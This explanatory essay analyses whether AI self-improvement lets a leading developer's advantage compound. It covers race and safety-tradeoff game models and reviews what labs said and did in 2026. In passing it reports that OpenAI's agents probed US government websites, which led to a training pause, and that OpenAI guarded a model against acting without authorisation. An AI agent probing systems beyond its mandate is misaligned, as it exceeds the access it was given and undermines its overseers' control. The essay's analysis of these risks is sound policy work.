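Burtsev includes this kind of feedback in a model with several developers. In one scenario, closed laboratories share very little, and only the leader is right at the threshold where improvements start to amplify themselves. The others are below it, and the gaps between the laboratories widen gradually over successive development cycles. In another scenario, every developer is below the threshold, but they share so much that their improvements amplify one another. The developers in the open scenario put in 20% less research effort, yet the step from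 human-level AI to superintelligence takes 2.8 years instead of 6.1.

Burtsev chose the numbers to illustrate the mechanisms, so the dates mean little. But the comparison shows that spillovers, by helping everyone move faster, can stop one company from getting far ahead. A government that does not want a single winner might prefer this outcome, but it would have less time to deal with any danger from the technology itself.

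### Amodei, Whitfill and the permanent lead

Bostrom's link between a fast takeoff and a single winner is most convincing if followers can only retrace the leader's path. The example with r at 1.5 also supports his view that one project can win even if the takeoffs overlap, since both developers are accelerating when the ratio reaches 64. But the leader would still have to turn its temporary advantage into lasting power before a ceiling on growth let the others catch up.

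Amodei made a more limited claim about the United States and China. He expected that building AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. If China couldn't get that many chips, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, at least for a while. He saw "at least the possibility" that these countries could turn their temporary lead into a durable one, because AI systems can help make even smarter AI systems. If China did get the chips, he expected both sides to have such AI. His case therefore depends on unequal hardware as well as self-improvement, which is why he used it to argue for export controls.

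Parker Whitfill, one of the economists who estimated r, thinks it is far from obvious that self-improvement favours the leader. In *Parker Whitfill's quick takes*, he imagines that OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8. A fast follower then uses GPT-8 to train GPT-9 and takes the lead without having paid to develop GPT-7 or GPT-8. He asks whether anyone has explained how OpenAI could stop GPT-8 from helping competitors, by law or by technical means.

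Replies to the post suggest that OpenAI could keep its best models for itself and sell weaker or narrower ones, or limit how much outsiders can use them. OpenAI already hides the full reasoning of some models so that competitors can't train on it. Another reply points out that someone will probably steal the weights, which would undo much of this protection.

Whitfill's example is more convincing about costs than about who ends up ahead. OpenAI can also use GPT-8 to train GPT-9, and it can start earlier because it has the model before its customers do. The follower takes the lead only if it has more hardware or better ideas, or if OpenAI pauses, for example for safety testing. Otherwise, free use of OpenAI's model brings the follower close behind at a much lower cost. That would still weaken the argument that leads compound, because the leader would be paying for research that mostly helps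 its rivals keep up.

A follower that rents GPT-8 uses OpenAI's hardware, so a chip shortage hurts it less, but OpenAI can cut it off. A follower that steals the model can't be cut off, but has to supply its own hardware. To entrench its lead, a developer would therefore probably need to withhold its best research models and have far more hardware than anyone who might steal them. Chan and colleagues note that the spread of capabilities could help preserve the checks that states and companies have on one another, so an entrenched lead could harm everyone else by weakening those checks.

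The developer might not have to withhold its models for long. Suppose it releases each model a month after starting to use it, and a follower can use the released version immediately. If r is 1.5, the follower's software is only 1.3 times worse than the developer's with twelve months left, but eight times worse with one month left.

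## How the prospect changes the choice between speed and safety

If leads compound, time spent on safety testing sets a developer back further, but an untested AI system might cause a disaster that harms everyone, including the developer. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) represents this trade-off in a small mathematical model. The model has no feedback loop, but it shows how the amount of safety competitors give up depends on the value of winning.

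### A race between two teams

Each team in the model has some level of capability and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The other teams never finish, so their safety levels don't affect this probability.

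A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins if its e is 0, and thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster if its e is 1.

Each team has a random capability between 0 and µ (mu), with every value equally likely. Giving up all safety adds 1 to a team's score, so µ measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 1, the weakest possible team could match a fully cautious team of the highest capability by dropping every precaution, but if µ is 10, doing so would close only a tenth of the gap.

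Suppose there are two teams, and neither knows its own capability or its rival's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation in 2013, when organisations knew their resources but not how hard AI would be to build. Both teams choose the same safety level, s, so each wins half the time. One of them considers lowering its safety by a tiny amount, ε (epsilon).

1. Its chance of winning rises by ε/µ.
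2. Winning instead of losing is worth se to the team, because the outcome is safe with probability s and its own success is then worth e more than its rival's. The expected gain is εse/µ.
3. The team would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now more likely by ε. The expected loss is ε/2.
4. The team keeps cutting safety until the gain no longer exceeds the loss. This happens when se/µ = 1/2, so s = µ/(2e).

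If µ is at least 2e, both teams choose complete safety. If µ and e are both 1, each team chooses an s of 0.5, and half of all races end in disaster. Each team still wins half the time, as it would if both were completely safe, but its expected payoff is 0.25 instead of 0.5.

### A bigger prize and a worthless second place

The model fixes the value of winning at 1, so a bigger prize has to enter through e. If winning, coming second and disaster have values on some ordinary scale, converting them to the model's scale gives:

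e = (value of winning − value of second place) / (value of winning − value of disaster)

With µ at 1 and invented values for the three outcomes, two teams that don't know their capabilities would behave like this:

| Case | Winning | Second place | Disaster | e | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |
| The prize doubles | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 33% |
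| The prize grows fivefold | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 44% |
| Second place becomes worthless | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| The prize doubles and disaster gets worse | 4 | 1 | −2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% |

A bigger prize makes the teams less careful, but e stays below 1 however big the prize gets, as long as second place is better than a disaster. If second place becomes worthless, e rises to 1 even if the prize stays the same. This suggests that fear of ending up with nothing could do more damage than hope of winning a large prize.

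In the last row, the prize has doubled but the teams are as careful as they were at the start, because they also have more to lose from a disaster. So expecting self-improvement doesn't have to reduce safety, even if it makes winning far more valuable. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be no better than losing control of AI has an e of 1, and e stays at 1 if both outcomes start to look worse together.

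Self-improvement could also raise or lower µ. If skipping a test brings the next generation of AI sooner and that gain compounds, cutting corners helps a team more and µ falls. But small differences in skill or hardware could also compound, which would spread the teams further apart and raise µ. With e at 1, the risk of disaster is 75% when µ is 0.5 and zero when µ is 2.

### More rivals and better information

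When n teams don't know their capabilities, the safety level is µ/(en). If µ and e are both 1, the risk of disaster is 80% with five teams and 50% with two. Each team in a larger field is less likely to win, so its own lack of precautions is less likely to cause a disaster, but it gains just as much from skipping them.

Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these risks for two teams:

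| µ | e | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes more risks when it is weak. If both capabilities are public, the leader keeps as much safety as its lead allows. With e at 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of only 0.2. This result supports Aschenbrenner's view that the tightest races are the most dangerous, but it assumes that a leader uses its whole lead for safety.

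Adding teams sometimes lowers the risk. If each team knows only its own capability, with e at 0.5 and µ at 5, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are five teams.

### What a month of delay is worth

Speed can reduce safety even if nobody skips a safety test. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if developers replace their systems twice as quickly, they have half as long to use each one for safety research. They then reach each level of capability knowing less about how to control systems that capable.

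Gan (2026) models three laboratories going through a takeoff in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. Each chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. Safety knowledge grows with time, and a catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all three. If they survive, one wins a commercial prize, and a laboratory that arrives earlier is more likely to win it.

Gan calculates how much an extra month would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe for a laboratory to accept the delay. Risk is measured as cumulative hazard, which is close to the probability of catastrophe when it is small. If one rule set the pace for all three laboratories, they would accept another month for a reduction of 0.0025. A laboratory that chooses its own pace would require 0.083, about 33 times as much. Its preference for earlier rewards accounts for 0.0025 of this, counting only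 a third of the hazard it creates adds 0.005, and competing for the prize adds the remaining 0.075.

The strength of that competition depends on how much a head start improves a laboratory's odds, which is exactly what compounding leads would change.

| Setting | Effect of a one-year head start on the odds against a rival | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head starts matter half as much | 1.6 times | 29.4 months | 49% |
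| Gan's baseline | 2.5 times | 18 months | 75% |
| Head starts matter twice as much | 6.1 times | 14.6 months | 81% |
| One rule for all three laboratories | No laboratory has a head start | 69 months | 6% |

The risk rises only a little in the third row because the laboratories already spend as much on capability research as the model allows.

These figures can't show that real laboratories are racing for a prize. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, then set the strength of the competition so that laboratories would choose that pace. The result also depends on safety knowledge growing with time. If that knowledge doesn't grow, delay only leaves people exposed to dangerous systems for longer, and even laboratories under a common rule would have no reason to slow down.

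### Whether to start at all

Developers may also have to choose whether to start recursive self-improvement. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) treats this choice as a game between two parties, which could be companies or countries. In October 2026, Vincent Conitzer, an AI researcher and game theorist, attended an event where some people described the situation as a Prisoner's Dilemma and others disagreed. In such a dilemma, each party does better by going ahead whatever the other does, but if both go ahead, both end up worse off than if neither had.

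In Conitzer's game, starting is worth 1 to the party that does it and nothing to the other. Each process also causes some expected damage to both parties. Conitzer calls this damage r, but here it is q, since r already stands for the returns to research effort. If the damage from two processes adds up, the payoffs are as follows, with party A's first in each cell:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
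| **A starts** | 1 − 2q, 1 − 2q | 1 − q, −q |
| **A holds back** | −q, 1 − q | 0, 0 |

With q at 3/4, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | 1/4, −3/4 |
| **A holds back** | −3/4, 1/4 | 0, 0 |

If B starts, A loses 1/2 by starting and 3/4 by holding back. If B holds back, A gains 1/4 by starting and nothing otherwise. So A starts in both cases, and B reasons the same way. Each loses 1/2, though neither would have lost anything if both had held back.

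With q at 1/4, both parties still start, but now they are glad that they did:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1/2, 1/2 | 3/4, −1/4 |
| **A holds back** | −1/4, 3/4 | 0, 0 |

With q at 3/2, starting harms even the party that does it, so both hold back without needing an agreement:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −2, −2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

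In the general table, starting changes a party's own payoff by 1 − q whatever the other does, so a party does better by starting if q is below 1. Both starting is better than neither starting if 1 − 2q is above 0, which means q is below 1/2. The game is therefore a Prisoner's Dilemma only when q is between 1/2 and 1.

### When the risks overlap

The damage from two processes might not add up. Perhaps self-improving AI always ends in catastrophe, or never does, and nobody knows which. A second process then adds no danger to the first:

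| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | 1 − q, 1 − q | 1 − q, −q |
| **A holds back** | −q, 1 − q | 0, 0 |

With q at 3/2, the payoffs become:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −1/2, −1/2 | −1/2, −3/2 |
| **A holds back** | −3/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt. If B holds back, A prefers to hold back as well, so mutual restraint is stable. But if B starts, A should start too, because the danger already exists and A might as well have the benefits.

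Conitzer compares this to two tenants of a house that may be extremely flammable. If it is, and either tenant lights a candle, everything burns. A tenant who expects the neighbour to light candles anyway gains nothing by sitting in the dark. Conitzer suggests that people might end up in this absurd position through habit, because their candles used to be too small to start a fire. Similarly, AI companies may expect one another to press ahead because they always have.

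The Prisoner's Dilemma disappears if the risks overlap fully. Both parties then start and benefit when q is below 1, and they are in a Stag Hunt when it is above 1. Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between full overlap and none. If a second process adds half as much damage as the first, his game is a Prisoner's Dilemma for q between 2/3 and 1 and a Stag Hunt for q between 1 and 2. Above 2, each party holds back whatever the other does.

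### The cost of being left behind

Conitzer assumes that a rival's process does a party no harm beyond the shared risk, and says a different assumption wouldn't affect his argument. It wouldn't affect whether a party should start, because the harm would be the same whichever option it chose. But it can affect whether both parties are better off when both start. Suppose the risks add up, q is 1/4, and a rival's start lowers the other party's payoff by 1. If both start, each gets −1/2 instead of 1/2. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each party still does better by starting but both would be better off if neither did.

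If leads compound, the harm may also depend on what a party does, since a party that starts too has a better chance of keeping up. Take the case with q at 3/2 in which both parties hold back. If a party that holds back while its rival starts loses an extra 1, the payoffs become:

| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A starts** | −2, −2 | −1/2, −5/2 |
| **A holds back** | −5/2, −1/2 | 0, 0 |

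This is a Stag Hunt, even though the risks add up. Each party would now start if it expected the other to. If starting alone also brings a gain of 1, the lone starter's payoff rises from −1/2 to 1/2, and the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. The technology is equally dangerous in all of these versions. The expectation that leads compound is enough to make two parties start something that neither would start if it had no rival.

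The size of these extra gains and losses depends on whether followers can catch up. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, varies the winner's advantage in a model of two unequal states. Each state either pauses or races towards superintelligence, with an assumed 15% risk of catastrophe if it races. When the winner's advantage is smaller, the threat of a less damaging catastrophe is enough to make a mutual pause stable.

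Roussel and colleagues also find that states race more readily when they are confident that superintelligence can be built. Evidence that self-improvement works could therefore intensify a race between states unless it also raised their fear of disaster. In some cases only the state that is behind races. The leader pauses because it has a good chance of winning anyway, and the pause gives its rival a chance to catch up.

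### Desperate followers and safer technology

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states competing over a risky technology and focuses on the choice facing the follower, the state that is behind. Each state can use the technology now or wait until it has learned how to make it safer. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the follower is too weak, the follower waits until it has caught up. If they are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, it cuts corners for a chance at the lead.

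A simplified calculation on Armstrong and colleagues' scale shows why. Suppose a follower is sure to lose if it waits. If it gambles, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 10% chance of causing a disaster. The gamble is worthwhile if e is above 0.25. If the follower's chance of winning is only 5%, e has to be above about 0.67. A follower that expects to fall further behind every month may also decide it has to gamble soon or not at all.

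In a very hostile race, letting the follower catch up can reduce the shared risk because the follower no longer needs to gamble. But Armstrong and colleagues found that when capabilities are public, a close rival makes the leader less careful. The results differ because states can wait and learn in Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's model, whereas teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model trade safety for speed in a single choice.

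The model by Trager and his colleagues also shows how safety research can partly defeat itself. Suppose a state must choose between a powerful version of a technology with a 20% risk of disaster and a weaker version with a 5% risk. If the state will accept at most 10 percentage points of extra risk for the powerful version, it chooses the weaker one. If researchers then halve the powerful version's risk to 10%, the state switches to it, and the risk of disaster doubles from 5% to 10%.

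Gan finds a similar but milder effect. If all three laboratories had to use 25% of their computing power for safety instead of 5%, they would also raise the share they use for capability research from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would still fall, from 75% to about 54%, but by less than if they had kept capability research at 50%.

### Many rounds, mistakes and rules

Conitzer admits that pressing a button once is a convenient simplification. Real developers can speed up, slow down and respond to one another. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change their speed at any time while safety knowledge advances at a steady rate. A disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's AI gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the danger is low. When it is high, racing is no longer stable and they pace themselves. At intermediate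 levels, they could settle into either pattern. Repeated choices make pacing easier to sustain because a firm that speeds up can expect its rival to respond, provided the rival notices soon enough.

Mistaken beliefs can undo this restraint. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can stop developing AI but cannot restart. If neither is confident enough that the other is rational enough to stop, both continue until disaster, even though each would stop if the other did. In Conitzer's case of overlapping risks, a single mistake is also dangerous. A party that wrongly believes q is 1/4 will start whatever happens. A rival that correctly puts q at 3/2 should then start too, since holding back no longer prevents anything.

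People may not weigh the risk as carefully as these models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. Each unsafe choice increased a player's own risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, raising the maximum from 60% to 90% did not significantly change how often people chose the unsafe option.

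The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one. Falling behind also seemed to matter, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. The effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses, neither of which was planned in advance. In the experiment, setbacks hurt only the player who took the risk, whereas an AI disaster would hurt everyone. The participants were also not running AI companies.

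The simple games also leave out regulators. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) describes a many-round race in which others may find out that a developer has ignored safety, and its products then earn nothing. A penalty could change Conitzer's Prisoner's Dilemma too. With q at 3/4, starting is better by 1/4 than holding back, so an expected penalty of more than 1/4 for starting would make both parties hold back. If the penalty applied to only one of them, the other would still start.

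All of these models treat a company or state as a single decision-maker, but its members may disagree about the danger. Conitzer mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic and accused both it and OpenAI of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". Employees who think q is higher than their directors do can resign, refuse to help or warn the public. This could make it harder for a company to start, or leave its decisions to the people who worry least.

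### Which game the parties are in

The answer depends first on q, the expected damage relative to the benefit. Nobody has measured q, and Conitzer doubts that people understand the possible outcomes well enough to say that starting is safe. The parties will act on their own estimates, so a state that believes q is 1/4 and a state that believes it is 3/2 can think they are playing different games, even with the same technology.

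The kind of danger may determine whether the risks from different developers add up. If every developer relies on the same method of controlling AI and that method has a hidden flaw, their risks largely overlap, and a promise to hold back is worth keeping as long as the other party keeps it too. If the main danger is that someone steals a model or makes a careless mistake, each new project adds to the chance of disaster, so holding back makes the world safer even after a rival has started.

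How much a developer loses by coming second depends on how long the leader can stay ahead. A follower that can copy the leader's methods or rent its models a few months later has less reason to take risks than one that expects to be shut out for good. The benefit of slowing down depends on what developers can learn in the meantime. A slower pace improves safety if they need time with each generation of AI to learn how to control it. If they can't learn much until far more capable systems exist, slowing down now helps little, and the case for it would depend on what people do with the extra time.

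## What developers have said and done in expectation of self-improvement

In game models of the race, developers who expect that any lead will compound may give up safety, time or money to avoid coming second. Real developers often talked about self-improvement in 2026, and some of their decisions fit this prediction. But they were also competing for customers and investors, which would push them toward many of the same decisions. A decision is good evidence for the accelerant argument only if the developer would probably have decided differently without the prospect of self-improvement.

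| Date | Who | Statement or decision | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Makes pausing depend on its lead | Competitors |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Expects to pause if rivals verifiably do | Self-improvement and rivals |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | Aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | Faster research |
| September 2026 | Jacob Coxon | Resigns from Anthropic | A reckless race to self-improving AI |
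| October 2026 | Google | Its leaders say AI is helping to build its next models | Self-improvement |
| October 2026 | Google | Uses computing power for research that it could rent out | Staying at the frontier |
| November 2026 | Anthropic | Withholds the causes of its speed-up | Rivals could use them to go faster |
| By November 2026 | Recursive and other start-ups | Set out to build self-improving AI | Self-improvement |

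### Promises to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. A rewritten version took effect on 24 February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model behaves similarly, keeping only as much safety as its lead allows.

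This is the clearest case of a developer weakening a safety commitment because of its rivals. But the policy covers dangerous capabilities in general, including help with biological weapons, so Anthropic need not have been worried about compounding leads. A company that stops work for several months loses sales and perhaps staff even if AI never does any research. Anthropic may also have thought that pausing would only put a less careful company in front.

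In a June essay about self-improvement, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI development would probably be good if it could be done effectively, but that everyone might be less safe if the least cautious developers used the time to catch up. It described three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the research while people set its direction, or AI builds its own successors. Anthropic considered the first unlikely and thought the evidence pointed to the second, in which efficiency gains already compound.

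Anthropic expects the kind of progress that would make a developer lose a lot of ground by pausing alone. This expectation led the company to defend continuing its own work and to look for a way for every developer to stop. According to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), it promised research into ways for developers to check that the others had really stopped, and it planned to talk to lawmakers about self-improvement. It gave no example of a test it had shortened or a model it had released early because of this expectation.

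Anthropic's secrecy is more directly connected to self-improvement. It redacted METR's assessment in November partly because the details could help others go faster, though it also cited commercial harm, the reason most businesses keep their methods secret. The company seems more willing to share how fast it is going. Two months earlier, it had encouraged competitors to publish measures like its index of AI-led research, as Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports.

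Axios reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it. But a developer that expects its lead to compound has a strong reason to withhold its best methods.

### Targets and forecasts

OpenAI has set an unusually specific goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The programme has already produced a "research intern", which the company declared finished in September 2026. The goal explicitly involves self-improvement, since it is to automate AI research.

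OpenAI could want to automate research even if it didn't expect the gains to compound. Skilled researchers are expensive and scarce, and a system that did their work would save money and could become a valuable product. A deadline may also impress investors. The target shows that OpenAI expects to automate research and wants to do it soon, but not what the company would sacrifice to meet the deadline.

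OpenAI also treats self-improvement as a hazard. On 17 November it rated a new model, GPT-6.2 Astra, High for self-improvement capability, the first model it had released with that rating. The blogger therandomarchivist reports in *2027* that OpenAI applied its strongest safeguards so far and tightened its internal security in case people misused the model or it acted without authorisation. In one test, the model rewrote a small language model's training process and cut the training time by an average of 43%. But the model had also reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for cybersecurity and its High threshold for biological and chemical capabilities, so its skill at AI research may not have been the main reason for the precautions.

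Forecasts from inside the companies now have self-improvement arriving sooner. In May, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at over 60%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In October, after new results on AI's ability to judge which experiments are worth running, he favored 2027 as the year for full self-improvement, therandomarchivist reports. Clark was forecasting what AI would be able to do, and did not describe anything Anthropic would do differently because of the earlier date.

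Google's most enthusiastic statements came with the launch of Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable public model at the time. In a video Google published on 14 October, co-founder Sergey Brin said the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". He cited the smaller Flash models that preceded Argon as evidence, and said Google would be a couple of models further on by the time viewers saw him.

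Google DeepMind was more cautious in its safety report on Argon. *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, compares the two accounts. In the safety report, Google DeepMind said it had found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research, based on a survey of 12 senior managers and specialists. Its index of Gemini's progress on 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon did better than the trend predicted, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power.

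The two accounts can both be true. An AI system can help to build its successor without measurably speeding up the whole process, and a rise of about 30% in the rate would matter if it is real. Still, Brin was helping to launch a product, so the safety report is the better guide to what Google had measured.

Vihan Jain, who leads work on self-improvement at Google DeepMind, wrote on X that the feedback loop speeds up when a team that refines models asks for an allowance of Argon instead of more chips. If Google's teams do this, they are already trading raw computing power for AI labour. That trade would make sense whenever Argon is useful, whether or not the gains compound.

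Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, has made both cautious and confident remarks about recursive self-improvement (RSI). "We are pretty far from the end state of RSI," he said in an October interview, according to Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*. Later that month, on the earnings call of Alphabet, Google's parent company, he told investors that he expected the next twelve months "to see continued acceleration because of RSI", as Search Engine Journal's *Google's Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026) reports. The remarks can both be true if the "end state" means full automation and the acceleration comes from AI assistance, but either one alone could give a very different impression of how close Google is.

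In these remarks, neither Brin nor Pichai cites a rival's progress as a reason to hurry. Their colleague Logan Kilpatrick came closer in September, when he said on a podcast that he hoped using AI in research would improve Gemini 4 and help Google regain ground on other developers, according to Playtech.ro's *Google DeepMind spune că AI începe să accelereze dezvoltarea altor AI*. But he was talking about a follower using self-improvement to catch up, whereas the accelerant argument starts with a leader pulling away. Google's catch-up plan also relied heavily on scale. Kilpatrick called Gemini 4 the company's largest and most ambitious pretraining run, and The Decoder reports that Pichai had told investors earlier in the year that the next generation of frontier models required "much larger base models".

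### Computing power and money

If developers expect automated research to give them a compounding lead, they should set aside a lot of computing power for it. The large companies don't appear to have published how much they reserve, but they have given some figures on how much they use AI agents. In August, OpenAI's research organisation ran its agents for 3.1 working days for every day a person worked, and about 30,000 research and engineering agents were active at once on Anthropic's main internal platform, according to therandomarchivist. These figures show heavy use of AI in research, but not which other work, if any, the companies gave up to make room for it.

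Pichai told Big Technology that Google's cloud business, which rents computing power to other companies, was giving up short-term revenue to leave more of that power for Google's own AI researchers. Google Cloud Platform had just grown by 82%, and he said everyone in the industry was short of computing power, so Google could presumably have sold much of what it kept.

Google is giving up money to stay at the frontier, but Pichai's reasons for doing so would apply even without a feedback loop. He told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, in *Sundar Pichai*, that a company at the frontier sees new capabilities earlier than others do. A better model also improves Google's products and gives its cloud customers something more valuable to rent later. The computing power goes to frontier AI development in general, not only to automated research.

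A change of plan would be slow to show up in data centres anyway. Pichai said that Google's computing power today reflects decisions he made in 2024. If a company decided in 2026 that self-improvement was close and ordered more hardware, much of it might not arrive until 2028. Alphabet expects its capital spending to rise significantly in 2027, from between $195 billion and $205 billion this year, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter*. But its cloud revenue rose 103% in a year, and customer demand on that scale could justify many new data centres by itself. A company can move existing chips from one use to another much faster, so a published breakdown of how it uses them would be better evidence of a change of plan than its total spending.

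Investors have also backed companies founded to pursue self-improvement. Conitzer names Recursive, Ricursive Intelligence, Mirendil and Discovery Loop. Recursive describes its work as "pioneering safe, self-improving superintelligence". *RSI Is the New AGI* reports the analyst Michael Spencer's observation that the latest very large seed rounds (the first investments in new companies) had gone to start-ups focused on self-improvement.

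Self-improvement is the stated purpose of these start-ups, so the prospect of it has clearly attracted people and money. It may also have increased competition by adding competitors. But investment in the start-ups is hard to reconcile with the claim that an early lead is decisive, because an investor who believed that Anthropic or OpenAI was about to gain a permanent lead would have little reason to back a newcomer. Investors may expect a new method to overcome the head start, or they may hope to sell the company to one of the leaders, and some may just be following the fashion.

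### Whether the talk is marketing

Sceptics have noticed that Anthropic published its June essay while it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Fortune (2026) reported that the company was then worth almost $1 trillion, and described the essay as urging an industrywide pause, though Anthropic had asked only for the option of one. Salvaggio (2026) writes in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that by mid-November the company was aiming for a valuation of $1.4 trillion. Less than two weeks before the planned sale, METR published its finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled.

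A company in that position gains if investors think its products will soon improve themselves. Those investors may accept years of losses for a stake in a company whose lead compounds, whereas they would want profits much sooner from an ordinary software business. Executives therefore have a reason to talk about self-improvement whether or not they expect it.

Salvaggio objects to more than the timing. He accepts that models have become much better at programming and mathematics, because developers can train them on problems with answers that a computer can check. But he doubts that this training improves the other abilities research needs. He cites a study in which AI agents worked on questions from unpublished papers and the papers' human authors acted as judges. The agents managed the engineering but kept pursuing approaches that had plainly failed. If he is right, the companies may be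 sincere but mistaken in treating progress on checkable tasks as progress on all tasks.

The usual reply is that warning of danger is an odd way to advertise. Conitzer wonders whether any company would choose to market its product by how much damage it can do. He thinks scepticism is healthy when companies are about to sell shares at very high valuations, but many of the employees who raise the alarm seem to him entirely sincere.

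The reply is weaker than it seems, because warning that a technology is dangerous also implies that it is powerful. If a company says its technology might escape human control, an investor may conclude that the technology is extraordinary and that this company is the responsible one to back. An AI company may therefore gain a good deal by saying its model is more capable than its rivals', whereas a cigarette maker gains nothing by saying its product is deadlier.

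The essay itself is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic wrote that its eightfold rise in code per engineer was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true gain in productivity. It also said that self-improvement would not immediately change how most people live, since AI cannot speed up things like elections or learn a drug's effects over decades without waiting. Conitzer says this is a fairly unspectacular picture of the future from a company not known for understating what AI could do. A company writing only to excite investors would probably have left these passages out.

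Talk of self-improvement doesn't guarantee a higher share price. Alphabet's shares fell 8.7% in after-hours trading on the day Pichai predicted further acceleration. One fall is weak evidence, especially as Search Engine Journal attributes the fall to disappointing growth in search advertising. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, saw "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's essay, which is probably about right.

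Of the evidence in this section, Jacob Coxon's resignation is the hardest to explain as marketing. He had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and he left Anthropic in September 2026 because, he wrote, both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". NDTV reported that he left before his equity vested, so he seems to have given up money to say it. That makes his belief credible, but it doesn't establish that he was right about why the companies were hurrying. In his post, as Conitzer quotes it, he doesn't identify a decision that either company made differently because it feared that a rival's lead would compound.

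Even insincere talk of self-improvement could intensify the race. If an executive exaggerates the prospect to raise money, a rival who can't see inside the company may take the claim seriously and speed up. The executive may then have to keep pace.

### What the record shows about the cost of waiting

Premise 3 of the accelerant argument is that a developer loses more by waiting when an early lead is worth more. What developers have said and done partly supports this. Anthropic believes that a developer that stops alone will lose its position, and it made its own willingness to pause depend on how far ahead it is. Google gives up revenue to stay at the frontier. But companies in many industries fear falling behind, and only Anthropic, in its essay, closely connects self-improvement with what a developer would lose by pausing.

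Developers do sometimes wait. Pichai told Kantrowitz that Google had taken longer over Argon than its other models because of Argon's capabilities. According to Search Engine Journal, a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon, was still in voluntary safety testing when Pichai spoke to investors. This seems at first to count against premise 3.

However, a late release mainly costs sales. It doesn't have to slow the feedback loop, because the company's own researchers can use a model long before the public can. Google could hold Argon back for testing while its staff worked on the models that would follow it. The premise is instead about a developer that stops training or keeps a new model from its own researchers until it has finished testing.

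If premise 3 is right, we should expect developers to resist this second kind of delay much more than a late release. At least one case goes against this prediction. OpenAI paused training of its latest models in September after its agents had probed US government websites, according to the Associated Press. But an actual incident may persuade a company to stop when a forecast of danger would not, so this case doesn't show how developers weigh such a delay when no incident has occurred.

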